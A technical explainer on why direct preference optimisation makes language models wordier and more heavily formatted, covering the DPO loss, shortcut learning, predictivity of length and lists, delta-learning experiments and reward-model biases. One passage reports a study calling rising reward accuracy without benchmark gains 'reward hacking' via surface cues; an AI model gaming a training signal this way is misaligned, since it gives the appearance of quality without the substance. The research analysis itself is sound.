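# Length and Style Shortcuts in Direct Preference Optimisation

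## How DPO learns from pairs of responses, and what counts as a shortcut

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and many developers of open models have since adopted it.

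Models often become wordier after DPO. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found answers about twice as long on average as those in the preference data. Headings, bold type and lists can also become more frequent. Several explanations fit this pattern. A popular one is that neural networks favour features that are simple to learn, and length is among the simplest features of text. Telling the explanations apart requires some understanding of the loss.

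### From comparisons to a loss

DPO usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). For a prompt $x$, write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, gives each response a score $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the difference between their scores:

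$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

In RLHF, engineers fit a separate network, the reward model, to predict these scores. They then use reinforcement learning to find a policy $\pi$ (the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses) that maximises

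$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. Beta controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. With a small beta, the policy can move far from the reference if doing so increases the reward.

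This objective has an exact solution, and DPO rests on it:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

The optimal policy takes the reference probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. The normaliser $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

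$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the awkward term cancels. What remains is a classification loss that contains no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

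$\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. The implicit reward of a response is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss on a pair is therefore $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$.

At the first step the model and the reference policy are identical, so every margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that after some steps the log probability of the chosen response has risen by 4 and that of the rejected response has fallen by 2. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 0.6 and the loss is 0.44. The gradient update pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, weighting each pair by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. Here the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.35, so pairs that the model already orders correctly have less and less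 effect on the update.

The label itself is a single bit. It records which response won and carries no trace of the reason.

### Where developers use DPO in 2026

Open post-training pipelines commonly place DPO between SFT and a final stage of reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI, both follow this order, and the rewards in their final stage come from checking answers automatically. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for keeping DPO in the sequence: it costs less than methods that sample from the model during training, it works where answers can't be checked automatically, and it leaves a better starting point for reinforcement learning than SFT alone.

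Preference pairs come from various sources. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the OLMo 3 data contain three kinds. For 125,000 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the winner and the loser from responses by a pool of 23 open models. Another 125,000 "delta learning" pairs set a stronger model's answer against a weaker model's, and a further 10,000 pairs are multi-turn. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage on a related public dataset that contrasts responses from a 32-billion-parameter model with those from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes over 100,000 pairs built for writing, instruction following and safety, and names length control as a success of DPO, so the method can also teach a model to keep to a given length. Other pipelines use variants of DPO,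 such as the Anchored Preference Optimization reported in *EngGPT2* (2026).

Developers also disagree about whether to sum or average log probabilities over a response's tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) when computing the loss. The original form sums them, but *Limite 1B* (2026) reports a form that averages them. The OLMo setting in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also averages them, with a beta of 5.0. For a response of 100 tokens, that comes to 0.05 per token, so beta values from the two forms are not directly comparable.

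### DPO as logistic regression

A language model is too complicated to solve on paper, so theorists replace it with a log-linear policy, in which $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\theta^\top \phi(x,y))$. The vector $\phi$ is a fixed list of numbers that describe a response, its features, and $\theta$ holds one weight for each. The log probability of a response is then $\theta^\top \phi(x,y)$ minus a normaliser that depends only on the prompt, and the normaliser cancels between the two responses just as $Z(x)$ did. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, write the result for one pair as

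$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \tilde\theta^\top \Delta\phi\big), \qquad \tilde\theta = \theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}, \qquad \Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. A feature with the same value in both responses contributes nothing. The regression can give weight to any feature whose difference helps predict the preferred response across the dataset, whatever that feature means.

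For example, a prompt might ask how many days February 2100 will have. The chosen response is "28. A century year is a leap year only when 400 divides it, and 400 does not divide 2100." The rejected response is "29, because 4 divides 2100." The chosen response is correct and 14 words longer than the rejected one, which is wrong. If correctness is scored as 0 or 1 and length is measured in tens of words, $\Delta\phi$ is $(1,\ 1.4)$. The first gradient step raises the weights on correctness and length in proportion to those two numbers. A model with all its weight on length would rank this pair correctly, and so would a model with all its weight on correctness. Distinguishing the two requires other pairs, such as one in which the longer response is wrong.

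Moya and colleagues divide the features into causal ones, which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones. They assume that changing a spurious feature while holding the causal ones fixed does not change human preferences. This is an idealisation for length, because a reader who wants the leap-year rule explained has a good reason to prefer the longer answer, and annotators may also reward padding. They allow for spurious features influencing annotators, and call these features spurious because they should not influence the model after training.

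### Cues, shortcuts and simplicity

In the February example, length is a surface cue, a property that a writer can change without changing the substance of the answer. The wrong answer would still be wrong if it were padded to 19 words. Bold type, lists and headings are also surface cues.

A shortcut is a surface cue that the trained model uses because it predicts the preference label, even though it does not determine quality. The term comes from research on image classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left. It scores well until the shapes swap positions, when its accuracy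 drops to chance because it had learned the locations. The paper distinguishes the opportunity for a shortcut in the dataset from the rule the model learns, and this distinction also matters for DPO. A dataset in which longer answers win offers such an opportunity, but only tests on the trained model can establish that it learned to rely on length.

Predictivity is how accurately a feature alone recovers which response was the chosen one. Curci and colleagues give a formula for a feature $f$:

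$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y_c) > f(y_r)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, P\big(f(y_c) = f(y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses. They state it for features that are present or absent, such as a bulleted list, but it serves for length too. If the chosen response is longer in 55 pairs out of 100, shorter in 35 and equal in 10, length has a predictivity of 0.60. The ideal for a surface cue is 0.5. Lists may then appear as often as they like, provided that they carry no information about which response won.

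Availability is how easily a network can extract a feature and use it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) raises availability by making a feature larger or more redundant in the input, and lowers it by encoding the feature through nonlinear transformations. Length is highly available on any plausible account, since every extra token adds to it. Correctness is less available in the February example, because judging the answer takes the calendar rule and some division.

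Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on a simple feature more than is warranted by how well it predicts. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature. For example, colour separates white swans from most bears with roughly one straight cut but misclassifies polar bears, while shape needs a more complicated boundary and gets nearly all of the animals right. Nobody has such a count for the correctness of a paragraph, and Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the field lacks a rigorous general definition of a feature.

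The definition includes the words "more than its predictivity warrants" because even an ideal classifier may make some use of a cue that correlates with quality. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure bias as a model's reliance on the easier feature minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it. Reliance on length alone does not show that a DPO model has simplicity bias. The logistic regression above is a useful baseline because Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were nearly free of the bias, while networks with even one hidden layer were subject to it. The data and the loss can by themselves produce whatever preference for length the linear model acquires.

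### Five candidate causes

Each of the following could make a model's output longer or more heavily formatted, and each predicts something that the others do not.

1. Surface cues predict the label in the training data. In MultiPref, a preference corpus that *BA-DPO* (2026) analyses, one response is at least one and a half times as long as the other in 58.7% of judgments, and the longer one wins 73% of those. If this is the cause, a model's reliance on a cue should track how well the cue predicts the label, alone and alongside quality. A linear model should pick the cue up as readily as a deep one, and data in which the cue carries no information should remove the effect. More data of the same kind should not.

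2. Networks prefer simple features. Reliance on length should then exceed that of an optimal classifier on the same pairs, and of two equally predictive cues the more available should get more weight. Length should also come early in training and crowd out subtler qualities. Park and colleagues suggest something of this sort to explain why standard DPO reached its best win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answers) early in one of their runs.

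3. The loss sums over tokens. If every token in both responses is slightly more probable than under the reference policy, say by 0.02 in log probability, a chosen response of 200 tokens gains 4 and a rejected one of 50 tokens gains 1. At a beta of 0.1 that yields a margin of 0.3 from length alone, and averaging over tokens brings it to zero. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that the sum overstates the reward of long chosen responses, understates that of short ones, and so drives verbosity. The step to verbosity is less certain than the arithmetic: a long response adds more terms to the gradient, but a large margin also lowers the weight on the pair. On this account a change to the loss should shorten the output with the data untouched, and bold type should matter only for the few tokens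 it adds.

4. The model extrapolates beyond the data. The loss compares only the responses in the dataset, while the finished model writes its own. Once those are longer than nearly everything in the dataset, no comparison has tested the implicit reward in that range, and a slight tilt towards length could steepen there. The implicit reward should then have little relation to length on the training responses and a strong one on the model's own output. New comparisons between responses of that greater length should weaken the effect.

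5. Judges reward the same cues. When a judge who likes long answers scores the results, longer output looks like progress, and developers who choose between models by win rate will select for it. This predicts a gap between win rates and measures that length cannot sway, such as tests with checkable answers. A judge who only scores finished models changes none of their weights. A judge who also labels the training pairs can turn the same taste into a cue that predicts the label.

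Several of these causes may operate at once, which makes any remedy's effect harder to interpret. A strong enough length penalty will shorten a model's answers whether the tendency to write long ones came from the labels, the network, the token sum or extrapolation, so its success is weak evidence about the cause. Experiments that vary one possible cause and hold the rest fixed provide better evidence. The natural place to begin is the data, by counting how often the longer or more formatted response is preferred.

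## How well length and formatting predict the preferred response in training data

### Human comparisons

People who compare two answers choose the longer one slightly more often than not. Park and colleagues measured response lengths in two datasets common in DPO research. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset of conversations with an assistant, chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In Reddit TL;DR, a collection of short summaries of Reddit posts, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. Both gaps are small compared with the standard deviation of lengths, which is about 74 tokens in HH and 14 in TL;DR.

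The average lengths allow a rough estimate of how often the chosen response is longer. If the two lengths in a pair were independent and normally distributed with those means and standard deviations, the chosen response would be longer in 51.5% of HH pairs and 55.6% of TL;DR pairs. The true figures may differ by a few points because real lengths are skewed and two answers to the same prompt tend to be similar in length.

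The gap is wider on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two models. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160 across 49,865 of these comparisons. Even when the average gap is modest, length can strongly predict the preferred answer in the pairs whose lengths differ most, as it does in the MultiPref judgments.

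### How a model's habits come to predict the label

In many newer datasets, language models wrote both responses. Usually, a pool of models answers the prompts and a strong model ranks the answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheaper method. A larger and a smaller model from the same family both answer every prompt, and the larger model's answer is marked as chosen regardless of what either answer says. The paper's hypothesis is that a difference in quality between two responses can improve a model even when neither response is better than what that model already writes.

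Curci and colleagues tested the limits of this method and began with a short proof. When the label records only which model wrote the response, any habit that separates the two models predicts the label. Take a yes/no cue such as the presence of a bulleted list. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has a list, and $b$ the share in which only the rejected one does. The predictivity of lists is then

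$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$$

Now let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the rates at which the larger and the smaller model use lists. Each rate also counts the pairs in which both responses have one, and these cancel in the difference, leaving $p_c - p_r = a - b$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

The absolute value is there because a cue that marks the rejected response is as informative as one that marks the chosen response. Curci and colleagues assume that the two models write independently, but the result holds without that assumption.

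Suppose the larger model uses lists in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. If their use of lists is independent, only the chosen response has a list in 56% of pairs ($0.8 \times 0.7$), and only the rejected one does in 6% ($0.2 \times 0.3$). In the other 38%, both or neither have a list, so these pairs count for half. The predictivity is therefore $0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75$, which equals one half plus half the difference of 0.5 between the two rates. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of pairs, so generating more with the same two models doesn't change how predictive the cue is.

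A cue that doesn't predict the preferred response across a whole dataset can still predict it well within each part. Suppose half the prompts are maths problems and half are coding tasks. The larger model, which writes the chosen responses, uses bold type in 90% of its maths answers and 20% of its coding answers, while the smaller model uses it in 30% and 80%. Both models use bold type in 55% of their answers overall, so its predictivity is 0.5. Within maths, however, the presence of bold type picks out the chosen response with 80% accuracy, and within coding its absence does so with the same accuracy. Since a language model reads the prompt before it writes, it can learn to use bold type for maths and avoid it for code.

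Pooling generators weakens the cue because the gap between the two models then varies from pair to pair. If the chosen response's generator uses lists 50 points more often than its rival in 60% of pairs and 50 points less often in the other 40%, the average gap is 10 points and the predictivity falls from 75% to 55%. The average gap disappears only if the judge ranks responses on quality alone and the cue is uncorrelated with quality across the pool. The first condition fails if the judge favours lists. Curci and colleagues acknowledge that the second can fail. If stronger models generally write longer answers, a bigger pool won't remove the advantage of length. The averaging must also happen within maths and within coding, or the domain-specific cues remain.

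### What Curci and colleagues found

To test the proof, Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from an existing DPO dataset for the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and replaced the responses. The original responses came from many models and were ranked by a judge model. The replacements came from one of five pairs of models, with the larger model's answer always marked as chosen. The table gives the length statistics for each version and the change in OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks after DPO. One benchmark tests instruction following, one tests truthfulness and two test mathematics.

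| Source of responses (chosen / rejected) | Chosen response longer | Median difference, characters | Change in score, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55.25% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-0.6B | 81.66% | 510 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-0.6B | 81.49% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Gemma2-27B / Gemma2-9B | 86.96% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo2-7B / OLMo2-1B | 47.72% | 0 | −0.88 |
| OLMo2-32B / OLMo2-1B | 43.84% | −8 | −0.44 |

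The five single pairs average −0.14 points. In the Qwen and Gemma data, a rule that always picks the longer response identifies the preferred one more than four times in five. Length can't fully explain the poor scores, though, because the OLMo pairs barely favour longer responses and did no better. The token sum described earlier doesn't explain them either, because the loss averaged log probabilities over tokens, a length-normalised form of DPO.

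Curci and colleagues recorded eleven style features other than length in answers to grade-school maths problems, including bold type, bulleted lists and the symbols that mark a final answer. They then trained a logistic regression to tell chosen from rejected responses using these features alone. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, where 50% is chance. It scored 83% on a generator pair from the OLMo 2 family, which they selected because it had little length bias. It scored 100% on a second pair, but they selected that one to show how extreme the problem can become, so the score is not typical.

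Some of the symbols that predict the preferred response may be part of the answer format the task requires. Curci and colleagues reply that a required marker would appear in both responses and so would not help predict the preferred one. This holds only if both models comply equally often. If a larger model follows formatting instructions more reliably, the marker would predict the preferred response and would partly reflect its quality.

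During training, reward accuracy (the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward) was about 27% higher on single-pair data than on the original, yet benchmark scores barely changed. The paper calls this reward hacking and attributes it to patterns in how the generator models write. A shortcut would produce this result, but some of the 27% may come from a difference in labelling. The original labels come from a judge that ranks answers one by one, and its errors and finer distinctions are harder to learn than "the larger model wrote it".

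Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, gave similar results. Each gained less from the Qwen3-4B/0.6B data than from the original, and three ended below their starting scores. This happened even though the researchers searched lower learning rates for most of the single-pair runs, after finding that rates suited to the original data damaged the models. For Mistral-7B, however, data from two other single generator pairs equalled or beat the original data, which raised its score by only 0.52 points.

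The original data had both more generators and a judge, so the comparison so far does not separate their effects. Curci and colleagues therefore built another dataset from nine models without a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark score and marked the response from the higher tier as chosen.

| Trained model | Average of single pairs | Nine models, no judge | Many models and a judge |
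|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using more generators closed about a third of the gap for Qwen2-1.5B, two fifths for Gemma2-2B, a sixth for Qwen1.5-4B and none of it for Mistral-7B. Much of the gain came from one instruction-following benchmark. Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.11 points there but lost 3.11 on grade-school maths and 2.72 on one coding test. Generator diversity therefore seems to help, but most of the original data's advantage comes from something else, and the judge is an obvious candidate.

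No experiment in the study directly changed the style of the responses. Curci and colleagues considered this impractical on a large mixed dataset, where the relevant cues differ between domains and nobody can list them in advance. The link from style to poor scores is therefore an inference. Their results also concern benchmark scores and reward statistics, so they are better evidence that surface cues interfere with useful learning than that they lengthen a model's answers.

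### The case for training on two models

Geng and colleagues obtained much better results from the same method. Using 264,806 prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data, they marked answers from Qwen2.5-3B as chosen over answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the pairs. The model's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, which has responses from much stronger models and rankings by GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. OLMo-2-7B-SFT averaged 55.0 when trained on the Qwen pairs and 54.8 when trained on the original data.

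Curci and colleagues tested five pairs of generators, but not the Qwen2.5 pair that worked best for Geng and colleagues, and the two studies also trained different models. Size alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Curci and colleagues found the same shortfall in models of seven and eight billion parameters. The choice of generators probably matters a good deal. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models and found that performance rose with the quality gap until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale scored by GPT-4o, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) also found that pairs from two models in the ZeroSearch family lowered a trained model's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

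The theory behind delta learning makes the dispute more precise. Geng and colleagues analyse a logistic regression in which a student learns to prefer one teacher's labels over a weaker teacher's. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosine similarities of the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher to the true parameters. Their proof of improvement needs, among other conditions,

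$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, \langle s, d \rangle$$

where $s$ is the part of the student's normalised parameters that has nothing to do with the truth, and $d$ is the corresponding part of the difference between the teachers. With $\alpha_0 = 0.8$, $\alpha_c = 0.6$ and $\alpha_r = 0.4$, the left side is 0.072, so $\langle s, d \rangle$ must stay below 0.09. In a space of many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the noise is usually tiny. Curci and colleagues object that the noise need not be random. By analogy, if a student already overuses lists and the larger teacher uses more lists than the smaller one, $s$ and $d$ point the same way, and training would amplify the student's fault.

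It is also unclear how well the labels in these pairs reflect correctness. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* checked labels based on model size against known answers. Only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs had one right and one wrong response. Among these, the larger model was right in 84.5% to 89.1% of agentic pairs (those from multi-step tasks), but in only about two thirds of reasoning pairs. If every other pair counts as a coin toss, as in the formula for predictivity, final-answer correctness predicts the label with only 53% to 54% accuracy for reasoning tasks and 56% to 59% for agentic tasks. In Curci and colleagues' Qwen3 data, length alone reaches about 82%. The two studies use different models and tasks, and one wrong answer can contain better reasoning than another, but the comparison shows how easily a surface cue could predict the label better than correctness does.

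A related experiment removed the difference between generators. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, sampled both responses from a single model, Nemotron-4B, and trained Nemotron-8B on four kinds of pair: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong and wrong over right. All four improved its maths score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Most of what the student learned did not depend on which response had reached the right answer. The result does not show whether that part was better reasoning, style or a general effect of further training.

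Geng and colleagues read some of their pairs and found that the larger model was not always better in any one way. Sometimes it was right where the smaller model was wrong. It often gave more detail on questions of fact, and on questions with short answers it sometimes wrote out its reasoning where the smaller model gave only the result. In the last two cases the chosen response is longer because it contains more, so a measurement of length cannot separate the effect of length from that of content.

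One controlled experiment isolated a surface cue. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer before training. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, the average rose to 81.1, and in some answers nearly every word was a heading. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 1.1, while training on pairs with three headings in both responses left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. When the two responses differed, the number of headings predicted the label perfectly, and the loss does not specify how many headings are enough.

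Another comparison kept the prompts, responses and starting model fixed and changed only the labels. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, and its labels matched the originals, which were based on model size, on 80.5% of pairs. Benchmark averages after training were similar, at 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the originals, but the student trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer. This difference probably came from the labels, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the labels passed GPT-4o's preference for long answers on to the student.

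### Lists and bold type

Curci and colleagues derived their formula for two generators, but it holds for any yes/no cue, regardless of who supplied the labels. It can therefore be used to calculate predictivities from the formatting rates that Zhang and colleagues measured in four sets of comparisons.

| Collection | Labels from | Lists, chosen / rejected | Predictivity of lists | Bold, chosen / rejected | Predictivity of bold |
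|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 38.8% / 31.7% | 53.6% | 7.6% / 4.5% | 51.5% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 34.5% / 27.9% | 53.3% | 3.2% / 2.6% | 50.3% |
| RLHFlow | Mixed sources | 15.0% / 10.8% | 52.1% | 2.4% / 1.7% | 50.3% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 61.7% / 50.0% | 55.9% | 42.8% / 16.8% | 63.0% |

AlpacaEval is a benchmark, not a training set. It compares models' answers with GPT-4's, so bold type may predict the winner there partly because stronger models use more of it. The cues look almost negligible in the other three collections.

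These percentages understate how well lists predict the preferred response, because they count every pair in which both responses or neither has a list as a coin toss. A model learns nothing about lists from those pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked only at pairs in which exactly one response was structured as a list. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection for training reward models, annotators had chosen the structured response in 65.5% of such pairs.

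Zhang and colleagues tested how few pairs favouring formatted responses are enough to teach a reward model to prefer formatting. They removed every response with bold type or lists from a version of UltraFeedback, then added pairs of answers identical except for the formatting, with the formatted one marked as chosen. A reward model trained on the cleaned data preferred lists in 51.0% of test pairs. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised that to 71.5%, and 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88.0%. A cue that varies in only 0.7% of pairs, and always favours the chosen response there, has a predictivity of 50.35% over the whole dataset. The reward model learned it anyway because no pair contradicted it. In real data, responses with lists also differ in content and are sometimes rejected, so real pairs should teach the cue less efficiently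 than these artificial ones.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people more directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. A second rewrite undid the change, so both versions carried traces of rewriting. Four reward models trained on Skywork preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The features' average correlation was +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models and people disagreed on only about 15% of pairs for structure. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often.

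How often longer answers won does not obviously explain the reward models' preference for length. In the Skywork sample, the correlation between length and the human label was close to the one for people judging the rewritten answers, and those people mostly preferred the shorter version. The preference may come from longer answers that won because they contained more content, whereas padded rewrites add only length, or it may come from the models' earlier training. The human figures rest on about 100 pairs per feature, too few for fine comparisons.

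Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on 1,000 further pairs in which GPT-4o had padded the rejected response. This reduced the preference for longer answers by 15.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 29.7). Disagreement with people over length fell by 3.4 points, well within the margin of error.

These experiments concern reward models, which learn from pairs through the same Bradley-Terry loss as DPO but do not write answers. Zhang and colleagues also measured the implicit reward of Zephyr, a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback. The reward was higher for the version with lists in exactly 50% of cases and for the version with exclamation marks in 72%. In UltraFeedback, lists are more common in chosen responses, and exclamation marks are slightly more common in rejected ones. These counts fit poorly with the paper's description of Zephyr's biases as consistent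 with its training data.

In their main DPO experiment, Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained on those pairs. They did this with four reward models, three of which had been trained on the artificial formatting pairs. All four resulting models used more bold type and more lists than before, including the one whose reward model had seen no formatted responses in training and was almost neutral about lists when nothing else differed. In that case, lists may have increased because they appeared in answers with other qualities that the reward model scored highly. Formatting increased more when the researchers repeated the cycle, sampling new answers from the updated model and scoring them again. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the model trained this way used about as much formatting as one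 trained in a single pass on all 60,000, and further rounds added more.

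## Why DPO can learn surface cues without any preference for simplicity

When longer or more formatted responses win more often than they lose, DPO can learn a shortcut. Moya and colleagues calculate how much of this shortcut the log-linear policy introduced earlier learns during training. In that policy, any reliance on length must come from the data and the loss.

### From the first step to the optimum

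Two averages over the training pairs determine the answer. The mean feature difference, $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$, measures how much longer or better the chosen response is on average. The matrix of second moments, $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$, measures how much each feature varies within pairs (diagonal entries) and how much two features vary together (off-diagonal entries).

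Write $z = \beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$ for the reward margin. The gradient of the average loss is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-z)\,\Delta\phi\big]$$

Every margin is zero at the start of training, so $\sigma(-z)$ is one half and the gradient is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu$. The first step therefore raises each weight in proportion to the mean difference in its feature. If chosen responses are longer on average, this step increases the weight on length, regardless of why they are longer.

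Later steps depend on the margins that earlier ones have produced. For small margins, $\sigma(-z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{z}{4}$. The error is below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. Putting this approximation into the gradient gives

$$\nabla L \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta$$

and the gradient vanishes when

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

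With one causal feature (subscript $c$) and one spurious feature ($s$), both scaled to a second moment of 1 and with a cross-moment of $\rho$, the solution is

$$\tilde\theta_c^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_c - \rho\,\mu_s}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \tilde\theta_s^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

Moya and colleagues identify two sources of the spurious weight. The term in $\mu_s$ is mean spurious bias, which arises when the cue is more common, or larger, in chosen responses. The term in $\rho\,\mu_c$ is correlation leakage, which arises when the cue varies together with quality, so that some of the weight that belongs to quality ends up on the cue. Either source can put weight on the cue without the other.

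When better responses tend to be longer, the second channel's term has a minus sign and reduces the reward for length. The word "leakage" is misleading in this case because it suggests that the channel adds to that reward.

### Two features, worked through

Suppose quality is the causal feature and length is the spurious one. Better responses tend to be longer, with a cross-moment of 0.5, and the mean difference in quality is 0.20. The table gives the optimal weights for five mean differences in length. Each weight is multiplied by beta to give the implicit reward per unit of its feature.

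| Mean difference in length | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Length relative to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 | −50% |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | −0.13 | −29% |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 40% |
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 100% |

When the length lead is 0.10, the optimum gives length no weight, even though chosen responses are longer on average. A quality lead of 0.20 and a cross-moment of 0.5 already imply a length lead of 0.10, so quality accounts for the whole difference. The optimum rewards length only for what quality leaves unexplained. When the length lead is 0.05, chosen responses are still longer, but by less than their quality implies, so the optimum penalises length.

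A mean difference in a cue is therefore not enough to predict the weight DPO will give it. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, argue that DPO amplifies a background feature when that feature is more likely in preferred outputs than in rejected ones. In their experiments, DPO made language models recommend popular products more often and obscure ones less often. Their condition describes the first gradient step well. However, in the table's rows for 0.05 and 0.10, the cue meets the condition but ends with a negative or zero weight, because another feature explains the difference.

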